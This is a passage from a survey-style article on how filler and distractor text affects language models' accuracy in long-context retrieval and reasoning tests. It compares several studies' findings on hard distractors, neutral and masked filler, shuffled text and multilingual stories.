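*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used far shorter inputs, of about 1,500 tokens. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages and gives them to a model along with the question. The paper tested two small open models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

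Each input held 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a BM25 search. The control version used four of these and 15 snippets that ranked far lower. The experimenters removed any distractor that contained the answer.

| Model | Answer snippet only | 19 hard | 4 hard, 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
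| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

These scores count only exact answers. The replacement recovered 6 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the second gain could be due to chance. Under a looser measure that accepts any output containing the answer, the gains were 7 and 9 points, and both were statistically significant.

Each model lost almost 30 points with the hard snippets, so the replacement recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The rest can't be attributed to length, because the control still contained four hard snippets. In Gao and colleagues' tables, about half of Llama-3.2-1B's total loss on Natural Questions at 4K appears when 20% of the filler is hard and the rest is random. If these small models behave similarly, the four remaining snippets could explain much of the unrecovered loss.

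The result also depends on snippet length. When the snippets were 80 words long instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain in exact answers fell to zero. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the right snippet easier to recognize.

### Reasoning models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. The researchers tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, on 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They placed random documents, an unrelated chat history or hard distractors before each problem. The retrieval datasets already had hard distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other tasks.

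Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80%. The largest was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, whose average score fell from 32.4 without distractors to 6.3 with hard ones. These averages are harmonic means, which depend most on the lowest scores, and one of the model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

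Hard distractors lowered ordinary average scores by 6 to 17 points more than random documents did, with the smallest gap for gpt-oss-120b and the largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap varied far more across individual datasets. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% with random documents and 33% with hard ones, while gpt-oss-120b scored 74% and 72%. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random documents (41%) than with hard ones (63%).

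These comparisons don't hold length fixed, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from resemblance. Lee and colleagues controlled for length in a smaller experiment that mixed kinds of distractor, shortening each one to keep the total constant. Every mixture did more harm than any single kind, and mixtures with hard distractors did the most. This confirms that content matters at a fixed length, but the attention formula doesn't fully explain the result, because under that formula replacing part of the hard text with random text should help.

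### Stories hidden in other stories

All these experiments sort filler into a few kinds, but Shi and Penn (2025), in *Semantic Masking in a Needle-in-a-haystack Test*, treated resemblance as a matter of degree. The evidence was a book summary from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They inserted the summary into the full text of a book and asked Llama-3.1-8B a question that the summary answers.

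The model answered 92% of the questions correctly when given only the summary, and 83% when the summary was inside the full text of the same book. Shi and Penn attribute the drop to resemblance, but the second input is also far longer. The book is also not an ordinary distractor, because it often contains the answer, and the model got 60% of the questions right with the book alone.

In a second experiment, Shi and Penn separated the effects of length and resemblance. They placed the summaries in other books and measured how closely the two books resembled each other by comparing numerical representations of their summaries. When they kept the length at about 25K tokens and varied the resemblance, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. When they kept the resemblance about the same and varied the length from 5K to 50K tokens, 2.9% changed.

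Shi and Penn conclude that resemblance matters more than length, but their evidence is thin. The experiment used only ten questions, each with 16 to 29 books. The model's success barely correlated with either resemblance (−0.08) or length (−0.05), so closer resemblance didn't reliably produce more wrong answers. Shi and Penn also couldn't find enough close matches, so the books covered only the lower part of the resemblance range.

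### How large the difference is

The table gives the extra loss from hard distractors relative to unrelated real text, so that the studies can be compared against the same baseline. Shi and Penn's experiment doesn't yield a comparable figure.

| Study | Models | Input length | Extra loss from hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Four open models, 1B to 80B parameters | 64K tokens | 10 to 16 points |
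| Luo and colleagues | gpt-5-mini | About 60K to 95K tokens | 3 to 4 points |
| Luo and colleagues | gemini-3.5-flash, grok-4.3 | About 60K to 95K tokens | −1.5 to 2.5 points |
| Repantis and colleagues | Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 1,500 tokens | 4.5 to 6 points, with only 15 of 19 snippets replaced |
| Lee and colleagues | Seven reasoning models | Mostly over 12K tokens, not matched | 6 to 17 points |

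Gao and colleagues' figures are averages over their four datasets. If the baseline is repeated sentences instead of random passages, the loss at 64K rises to between 13 and 35 points. Estimates of how much filler matters therefore differ partly because they use different baselines.

The number of distractors probably explains part of the remaining gap between Gao and colleagues' results and Luo and colleagues'. A 64K input full of hard passages contains about 500 wrong passages that a model could pick, while the document test has at most four distracting documents, however long they are. The two groups also tested different models, but size alone doesn't make a model robust to hard passages. Qwen3-Next-80B's score dropped about as much as Llama-3.1-8B's when hard passages replaced random ones at 64K, even though it did much better with random passages at 128K. None of the studies tested the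 strongest models of late 2026, and only Gao and colleagues varied the share of hard text at a fixed length beyond 100,000 tokens.

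## Whether neutral filler has a cost of its own

The fixed-length experiments show that hard distractors lower accuracy more than neutral filler does, but not whether neutral filler lowers it by itself. If length alone lowers accuracy, a model that passes a test with 128,000 tokens of essays has overcome a real difficulty. Otherwise, passing shows little more than that the model accepts 128,000 tokens, and is almost no guide to how it will handle harder inputs.

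### Reciting the evidence without using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models still solve problems in long inputs when they have no trouble finding the evidence. They cut short problems in two and put filler between the parts. The evidence came at the very start of the input, where models find text most easily, and the question came at the end. They used four tasks:

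- VarSum: the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three
- GSM8K: school maths problems, with worked steps included in the evidence
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions, with the answer options after the filler
- HumanEval: short programming tasks

Du and colleagues used Paul Graham's essays as filler and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a separate run, they told the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only perfect copies.

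With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same number as without filler. Its accuracy on those problems nevertheless fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Mistral's results on VarSum show the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%, while its rate of perfect copies fell by only one point. Some other results are less clear. On GSM8K, Llama lost 12.3 points of accuracy and 10.1 points of perfect copies, so trouble finding the text could explain most of the loss. On MMLU, Mistral's copying got worse by more than its accuracy did.

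The copying test shows that a model can reproduce the evidence when told to, but not that it uses the evidence while answering. The MMLU prompt asked for the number of the correct option straight away, so the model could not restate the problem first.

### Blank and hidden filler

Essays might distract a model even if they have nothing to do with the problem, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. They first placed it between the evidence and the question, then before both, so that the evidence was right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it but numbering the remaining tokens as if it were still there. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler. The scores without filler come from the essay experiment, but they differed by up to 2.3 points in the other experiments.

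| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace between | Whitespace before | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself lowers accuracy, because accuracy fell even when the model had nothing else to read. The MMLU row is their strongest support, since the loss is about 20 points regardless of the type of filler or the position of the evidence.

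The other rows are harder to explain by length alone. Llama lost 19.6 points on GSM8K with the filler masked and only 7.0 with whitespace in its place. If masking only removed a distraction, it should have lowered the score no more than whitespace did.

Larger models lost less accuracy when the filler was whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and at most about 3 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points on any task and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but this is well below the score expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

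Du and colleagues also tried asking the model to recite the relevant text, then giving it only that text and the question in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain are unrelated to length. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, the same method raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points. Those inputs contain other documents that may be related to the question, so the gain could come from removing distractors.

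The remedy shows that Mistral could find the evidence and solve the problem separately, but did worse when it had to do both at once. It doesn't show whether the number of tokens or the content of the essays lowered its performance, because the new prompt removes the essays and their tokens together.

### Finding a code in neutral text

Liu used a task that requires no reasoning. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ended by asking for that code in the same words. The evidence stood at a random depth, and Liu compared four conditions:

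- short: no filler
- neutral: random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
- competing: statements with the same wording as the evidence, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51
- masked: filler that the model can't attend to, with the positions kept

The five open models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Liu tested all of them at 512 to 2,048 tokens, and some at up to 32,768.

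Besides accuracy, Liu measured the probability the model gave to the correct code. The loss, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability in the short input to the probability in the long one. A loss of 1 nat means the probability fell to 37% of its value in the short input.

Neutral filler had almost no effect on performance, except on OLMo-2-1B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32K tokens with all three kinds of neutral filler, and the median loss never exceeded 0.006 nats. Three other models did about as well up to 4K tokens. OLMo-2-1B had a loss of 0.57 nats and an accuracy of 91% at 2,048 tokens.

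Competing statements in the same positions cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8K to 32K tokens. The median loss rose from 2.82 nats at 8K to 4.76 nats at 32K, and a loss of 4.76 nats means that the correct code's probability fell by a factor of more than 100.

### Conflicting codes

This contrast exaggerates the harm that same-format statements do. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, about one in 51 competing statements was also about the river and gave a different code. Inputs contained an average of 0.8 of these conflicting statements at 512 tokens and 50.5 at 32K. As in Ghaffari and colleagues' test with conflicting codes, even a perfect reader could only have guessed which code was correct.

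Such a reader would do best by giving every code for the river the same probability. With n conflicting statements, its loss would then be ln(n + 1) nats. The table compares this loss with Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Conflicting statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

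About half of the measured loss was unavoidable because the question had no single right answer. At 32K tokens, a model that split its probability evenly among about 51 codes would have a loss of 3.9 nats, more than four-fifths of the median loss of 4.76. Most of the drop at long lengths therefore comes from the ambiguous question, and only the remainder is a failing of the model.

Statements that shared the format but named a different noun did little harm. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting statement, the five models got 97% to 100% right, and their average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats. With at least one conflicting statement, they got 25% to 52% right, and their average loss was 1.38 to 3.24 nats. Liu also inserted up to five extra statements that never named the right noun, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

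A single conflicting statement multiplies the loss by about 46 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, based on the figures in Liu's table. Liu writes that the factor is 9 to 110, but that range compares inputs without conflicts to inputs with one or more.

The finding about format holds only for short inputs. At 512 tokens, each input contained about 40 competing statements, and nearly half of the inputs happened to have no conflict. At 4,096 tokens and above, every input had at least one conflict. The experiment doesn't show what thousands of same-format statements about other nouns would do at 32K.

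### Attention and the size of the loss

For each model, Liu also picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short input. In every trial, Liu averaged these heads' attention mass on the evidence from the last token of the question. The average was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short inputs and between 0.17 and 0.31 when the evidence was among competing statements.

Liu then tested how well this measure predicts the loss. In 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens, the negative logarithm of the attention mass explained between 35% and 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of the input length explained between 2% and 8%. At 8K to 32K tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and length explained 2% to 3%.

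These results agree with the softmax account but don't prove it, because Liu only observed attention and never changed it. When an input contains several codes for the river, a sensible reader would divide its attention among them, so the conflicting codes both lower the attention mass and make the answer uncertain. In inputs without conflicts, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although there was little loss to explain.

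The low figures for length may also understate its effect. Length varied only fourfold in each analysis, while the filler ranged from harmless to contradictory, and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much variance. The near-perfect scores with 32K tokens of neutral filler are better evidence that length does little harm to retrieval.

### Why masked text is a poor control

The masking experiment is Du and colleagues' strongest argument because masking removes every distraction. Liu repeated it on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, so the effect isn't limited to the models Du and colleagues used.

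Liu then applied the same masking to the secret-code task. At 32K tokens, masking random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it at all. With all three kinds of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when Liu masked it.

Liu's explanation is that masking creates gaps that are absent from training. Many models encode the distance between two tokens by rotating their queries and keys, a method called rotary position encoding (RoPE). In ordinary text, two tokens 30,000 positions apart have about 30,000 tokens between them. After masking, the evidence is still that far from the question, but the model has no tokens to attend to in between. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) gives a theory of how this encoding fails in long inputs, so distance may cause some harm even without a gap.

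The comparison shows that length doesn't explain the drop in performance from masking, at least for this model and task. It doesn't test the proposed explanation. The effect also varies a lot between models, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking worsened performance by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

For retrieval, the evidence supports Liu. Visible neutral text does little or no harm to a model's ability to find one plainly worded statement, so a needle test with such filler mainly measures how much text the model accepts. However, the direct evidence at 32K comes from one small model, and neutral text may matter more when the input also contains hard distractors. In Gao and colleagues' mixtures, adding repeated sentences lowered accuracy when hard passages were present.

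### What remains of the case for reasoning

Liu's reply is weaker for MMLU, which requires knowledge and some reasoning as well as retrieval. Liu compared visible and masked filler on MMLU only with Qwen2.5-1.5B and only up to 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with masked text. There is no matching result for visible filler at 30,000 tokens, so the losses with masked filler at that length could come from the gap, the length or both.

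Whitespace did far more harm, lowering the score to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, though it had no effect at 2,048. Liu takes this as a sign that some forms of length do hurt reasoning. The drop may instead have occurred because thousands of blanks are a strange input. If so, whitespace isn't a neutral control either, and length may not have caused the loss that Du and colleagues found with the evidence next to the question.

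Du and colleagues' first experiment used essays as filler, in ordinary, visible prose with no gap, and Llama lost 21.4 points on MMLU with just 7,500 tokens of it. Liu leaves this experiment out when describing whitespace as the only visible baseline in their work and masking as the only remaining evidence for a pure effect of length. Essays may distract more than random words do, but many needle tests use the same kind of filler.

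Newer experiments with visible prose suggest that how much neutral filler lowers accuracy depends on the model. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed whole GSM8K problems at the end or in the middle of unrelated Wikipedia and news text, and in the middle of other maths problems with worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on 50 problems at about 64K tokens.

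| Model | No filler | Neutral text, problem at end | Neutral text, problem in middle | Solved problems, target in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 58% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 86% | 72% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Three of the five models lost at most 2 points, or one problem in 50, to neutral text in either position. Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of its score when the problem was in the middle, and a second run with different random choices showed a similar drop. GLM-4.7-FlashX also seems to have lost accuracy, but with 50 problems the difference between its two positions could be due to chance.

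Passing a test with neutral filler can reveal little about how a model handles other filler. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of neutral text, but only 8% when the filler consisted of solved problems. Nearly all its wrong answers with that filler matched the answer to one of the filler problems. Some matches would occur by chance with so many problems in the input, but the model probably often solved a filler problem instead of the one it was asked to solve.

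School maths may be too easy to show how much neutral filler lowers a strong model's accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before 400 olympiad maths problems. All five reasoning models scored lower, with losses ranging from 2.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 73.8% to 64.0%.

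The models also wrote 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens before answering. To see what the models left out, Rodionov and colleagues examined how Qwen3-32B solved easier maths problems. With filler, it wrote almost as much before its first candidate answer as it did without filler, but 36% less afterwards, with fewer attempts to check the result. When they removed the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and let it continue, it finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler and 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler.

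Shorter reasoning probably explains only part of the loss. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, to reason at nearly its normal length despite the filler. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it still lost 2.3 points on a set of maths problems, compared with 3.1 before the training. A few hundred unrelated tokens were enough to cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, so the mere presence of other text, and not only its length, shortens reasoning.

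When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, which are closer in subject to the problem, the scores of the two models they tested changed by half a point or less. The lemmas aren't other problems, though, so a model couldn't solve one by mistake.

The size of the loss varies between studies. Lee and colleagues found that random documents lowered the scores of seven reasoning models by between 3 and 27 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In their test, gpt-oss-120b lost the least, but it lost 21 points on GPQA when Rodionov and colleagues used Shakespeare as filler. The two groups used different amounts of text and different scoring rules.

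In Arjmandi's tests on BABILong, Claude Opus 4.7 almost always gave correct answers to retrieval questions, which depend on one fact, both without filler and with 32K tokens of book text. On reasoning questions, which require two facts, its score fell from 90% without filler to between 35% and 40% at 32K. Each score rests on only 20 questions, but the drop is too large to be chance.

Neutral filler therefore does lower reasoning scores, at least for some models and tasks, and a reasoning test that uses it measures a real effect. Whether this drop shortens the measured context length depends on the passing threshold. All five models that Rodionov and colleagues tested would pass the olympiad test at 64,000 tokens if a tester required 85% of the score without filler, but only Gemini 3 Flash Preview would pass at 95%.

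## Essays, papers and shuffled sentences as filler

Essays, plays, news articles and random words have all served as neutral filler, although they differ in subject, format and whether each sentence follows from the last. Some experiments that varied the prose found that evidence was easier to find in filler that resembled it more.

### Chroma's needle tests

*Context Rot*, a report Chroma published in July 2025, contains the widest set of these experiments. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using Paul Graham's essays and research papers from arXiv as filler. They tested each model on 88 inputs for each combination of evidence and filler, covering 8 input lengths and 11 depths. To grade the answers, they used GPT-4.1, whose instructions they had adjusted until it agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time.

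Chroma sells retrieval software, which lets developers give a model less text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly. It released its code, so others can repeat the tests. The report shows accuracies only in charts, so the direction of an effect is clearer than its size.

The first experiment varied the wording of the evidence. For the essays, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" For the papers, it was which fast reranker (a program that puts search results in a better order) is preferred for scientific domains. Hong and colleagues wrote eight answers to each question, some closer to its wording than others. To measure closeness, they used embedding models to turn each question and answer into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The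 scores ran from 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the reranker question.

In short inputs, the stronger models did well even when the evidence was worded very differently from the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for such evidence than for evidence worded like the question. The same models had answered these questions in short inputs, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain the drop. The position of the evidence in the input made no notable difference. The earlier benchmark NoLiMa had removed the words that question and evidence share, but most of its questions also require outside knowledge, and Hong and colleagues wanted to test wording alone.

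A tester can increase a model's measured context length without changing the filler by wording the question more like the evidence. This probably works because a closer match raises the evidence's raw attention score, which widens its margin over every piece of filler.

### One look-alike or four

In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues started with evidence that was worded much like the question and that models usually found at any input length. They then added one or all four of their hand-written look-alikes at random depths. One look-alike begins, "The best writing tip I received from my college professor", and recommends daily practice. The four sentences total only about 100 tokens, so they hardly change the length of the input.

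A single look-alike lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The same four sentences did more harm in longer inputs, which suggests that the essays around them are not inert. This fits the softmax account, in which neutral filler and look-alikes add to the same total.

Some look-alike sentences hurt performance more than others. When the evidence about writing was placed among research papers, the third look-alike did the most harm, and the second and third appeared most often in wrong answers. If the numbers follow the order of the sentences in the report, the third is advice from a high school classmate and the second is the college classmate's worst advice. The fourth, a tip the speaker has since rejected, repeats nearly the whole question, so similarity to the question's wording doesn't by itself predict how much harm a look-alike does.

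When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave confident but wrong answers. A test that marks both as failures would give the two kinds of model the same context length, though a user might much prefer the first kind.

The same caution affected the results of a test with more realistic filler. Hong and colleagues used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past conversations between a user and an assistant. They gave models either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. Most of the history is unrelated to the question, but some of it looks relevant, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect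 of text that only looks relevant.

### Writing tips among research papers

In the third experiment, Hong and colleagues put the writing evidence and the reranker evidence into both the essays and the papers. If evidence is hardest to find in text on its own subject, models should find reranker evidence more easily in essays and writing evidence more easily in papers.

Only the first half of this prediction came true. In the essays, models did much better with the unrelated evidence about rerankers. In the papers, they did about equally well with both kinds of evidence. Differences in similarity can't explain this, because the papers had the smaller gap in accuracy but the larger gap in similarity. Hong and colleagues measured how close each piece of evidence was to the most similar chunks of the filler. In the papers, matching evidence scored 0.654 and unrelated evidence 0.394, compared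 with 0.529 and 0.368 in the essays.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the effect of similarity is not uniform. Their results could also reflect a difference between the questions, since each set of evidence came with its own question and one may be easier. The following accuracies are invented, on the assumption that reranker evidence is always 5 points easier than writing evidence and that sharing a subject with the filler always lowers accuracy by 5 points.

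| Evidence (invented scores) | Among essays | Among papers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing advice | 80% | 85% |
| Rerankers | 90% | 85% |

Scores are 10 points higher with the reranker evidence than with the other evidence when the filler is essays, and no higher when it is papers. This matches the pattern in the report, but evidence that blends in with the filler lowers scores by the same amount in both cases. The assumption that reranker evidence is easier is plausible, because its wording was generally closer to its question, and the first experiment showed that closer wording helps.

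So the near-tie in the papers neither refutes nor confirms the idea that retrieval is easier when the filler is unlike the needle. Two topics with one question each are too few to separate the effect of subject from that of other differences between Graham's essays and research papers, such as vocabulary, sentence length and citations. Hong and colleagues also decline to generalize from them.

### Coherent text is harder than shuffled text

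In the last needle experiment, Hong and colleagues compared the filler in its original order with the same filler after shuffling its sentences. Shuffling removes only the connections between consecutive sentences and keeps the subject, vocabulary and length the same. They had reason to expect that it would make the test harder, because the needle, a sentence about a classmate's advice, should stand out more in a coherent essay than among unconnected sentences.

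All 18 models did better on the shuffled text, whichever evidence and filler Hong and colleagues combined.

Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Haystack*, found the same in documents with no added text. They tested five models on US court opinions published after July 1, 2024, too recent to have been in the models' training data. The tasks were to determine whether the court had affirmed or reversed a decision, whether a named author appeared in the opinion, and whether the opinion cited a given case. For the last task, half of the citations were fakes with altered digits. They left each opinion as it was, moved pieces of text a short distance (a local shuffle) or scattered them across the whole document (a global shuffle).

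| Model | Original order | Local shuffle | Global shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |

Global shuffling cut GPT-4o's error rate from 27.7% to 12.9%, a large difference given that the models scored about 50% without the document. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose about three times as fast with the length of the opinion when the text was in its original order as when it was shuffled.

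Srikumar and colleagues treat the global shuffle as equivalent to a needle test and conclude that needle tests overstate how well models find references in legal documents. That goes too far, because the usual needle test leaves its essays in order. In this respect, Kamradt's essays are harder filler than they would be with their sentences shuffled. The tasks also suit shuffling because they involve finding names or citations, which it leaves intact, rather than following the court's reasoning, which it would break up.

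One possible explanation for the advantage of shuffled text is that coherent filler contains whole passages that look like answers. An essay may contain a paragraph of advice about writing, which shuffling breaks into sentences that mean little alone. But models also did better on shuffled text when the evidence was on an unrelated topic, so this can't be the full explanation. Models may also overlook an inserted sentence because they treat it as part of the surrounding argument. The court opinions suggest that this explanation is incomplete too, because nothing had been inserted into them.

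Srikumar and colleagues suggest that models follow a text when it is coherent and search directly for the item when it isn't. A local shuffle would then do the most harm because it disrupts the coherence without removing it. This explanation accounts for the whole pattern, but they came up with it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could be at work. Neither team measured attention. Comparing the attention mass on the evidence in original and shuffled text would show whether coherent prose draws more attention away from the evidence or does its harm in some other way.

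Other work bears on the same property but doesn't settle it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found that most models' accuracy barely changed as more shuffled book passages preceded a question. However, it did not test the passages in their original order, and the question came last, where unrelated text does little harm anyway. *MMLongEmbed* (2026), a benchmark for embedding models, pads its documents with whole Wikipedia articles instead of loose sentences, on the grounds that unnatural breaks would make the distractors easy to spot. Chroma's result suggests that whole articles are also harder for language models than loose sentences.

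Some tasks are hard even when the text has no structure. Hong and colleagues also had models copy out a text made of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Models copied less accurately as the text grew from 25 to 10,000 words, and they were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Some added words that weren't in the input. Because the output grows with the input, the failures may come from writing a long text rather than from reading one.

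### Books against paragraphs from the same task

An older result contradicts the simple rule more directly. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduced FLenQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, one paragraph might say that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and another that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. In a second task, the model works out what kind of room a person is in, and in a third it applies a rule to two facts.

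Without padding, an input was about 250 tokens long. Levy and colleagues extended it to as many as 3,000 tokens with three kinds of text:

- copies of the two paragraphs themselves
- paragraphs from other questions of the same task, except any that mentioned the same people or things
- a continuous stretch of text from a collection of books

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% at 3,000 tokens, far below the models' maximum input lengths. Using copies of the evidence as filler also lowered accuracy, though for the two GPT models it did so less than irrelevant text. Copies can't distract a model from the evidence, so this loss resembles the one that Du and colleagues found with blank filler. However, the same two paragraphs repeated a dozen times are unusual input, as is whitespace.

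Levy and colleagues expected filler from books to be easier for models to handle than paragraphs from the same task, because a model should be able to tell that it is irrelevant. But the book filler reduced performance more in most models.

The result is less strange given that none of the same-task paragraphs mentioned Samantha Arnold or Julian Barton, so a model could still find the evidence by matching names. The paragraphs shared the evidence's format but gave no competing information about either person. The codes for other nouns in Liu's test were similar, and they also did little harm in short inputs.

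The two fillers also differ in coherence. Same-task padding is a string of unconnected paragraphs, while the book text is a continuous narrative that the evidence interrupts. If coherent text is harder for models, as Chroma later found, the books' coherence would have made them the harder filler. Finally, the prompt for one of the tasks introduces the text as "some facts", which fits the same-task paragraphs much better than a novel. This mismatch might encourage models to reply that the text doesn't contain enough information, which they did more often with longer inputs. Levy and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

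Newer models have nearly solved the test at this length. In *Eureka* (2024), nine models' scores fell by 7% to 31% as inputs grew to 3,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-4o scored 96% when the two paragraphs were together at the start, but 77% when they were in random places. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores at 3,000 tokens of 97.9% for the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 96.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 82.0% for Phi-4, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Both reports combine the two irrelevant fillers in one score, so they don't show whether books are still harder.

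### The same kind of story in seven languages

Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, used a similar task and found the opposite order. For their benchmark, MLRBench, they took short stories in which people move between rooms and pick things up, translated them from English into six other languages, and scattered their sentences through background text. A model might be asked where the football was before it was in the garden.

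They tested Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of background text: passages GPT-4 had written to match the story's sentences in style and grammar but not in content, natural passages from an existing question-answering dataset, and random characters.

| Background | 2K | 4K | 8K | 10K | 12K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation stories | 73% | 72% | 71% | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| Natural passages | 75% | 75% | 73% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
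| Random characters | 75% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 74% | 75% |

The fillers rank in the order the simple rule predicts, but the averages for the hardest and easiest differ by only 3 points. At a threshold of 70%, all three would give the same effective length of at least 12K. At 75%, imitation stories would fail at every length, while random characters would pass up to 10K, so a small difference can matter when scores are close to the threshold.

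These scores are also high for this benchmark, on which the same model averaged at most 48% at 2K over all tasks and languages, so the comparison probably covers only an easier part of the benchmark. The lengths are short, and the differences might grow at 128K.

The imitation stories resemble the evidence in style, and Levy and colleagues' same-task paragraphs resemble it in both style and purpose. In both cases, resemblance alone mattered less than one might expect. Rodionov and colleagues found something similar when they swapped Shakespeare for mathematical proofs. None of these fillers contained anything the model could mistake for the answer.

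### A question among other questions

The maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) shows what happens when the filler does contain such a thing. Besides neutral prose and school maths problems with worked solutions, they used the same kind of problems without solutions as filler. They tested lengths of 8K, 32K and 64K and added four newer models to the original five. These are the scores at 64K, with 50 problems each.

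| Model | Solved problems, target in middle | Bare questions, target in middle | Bare questions, target at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 92% |
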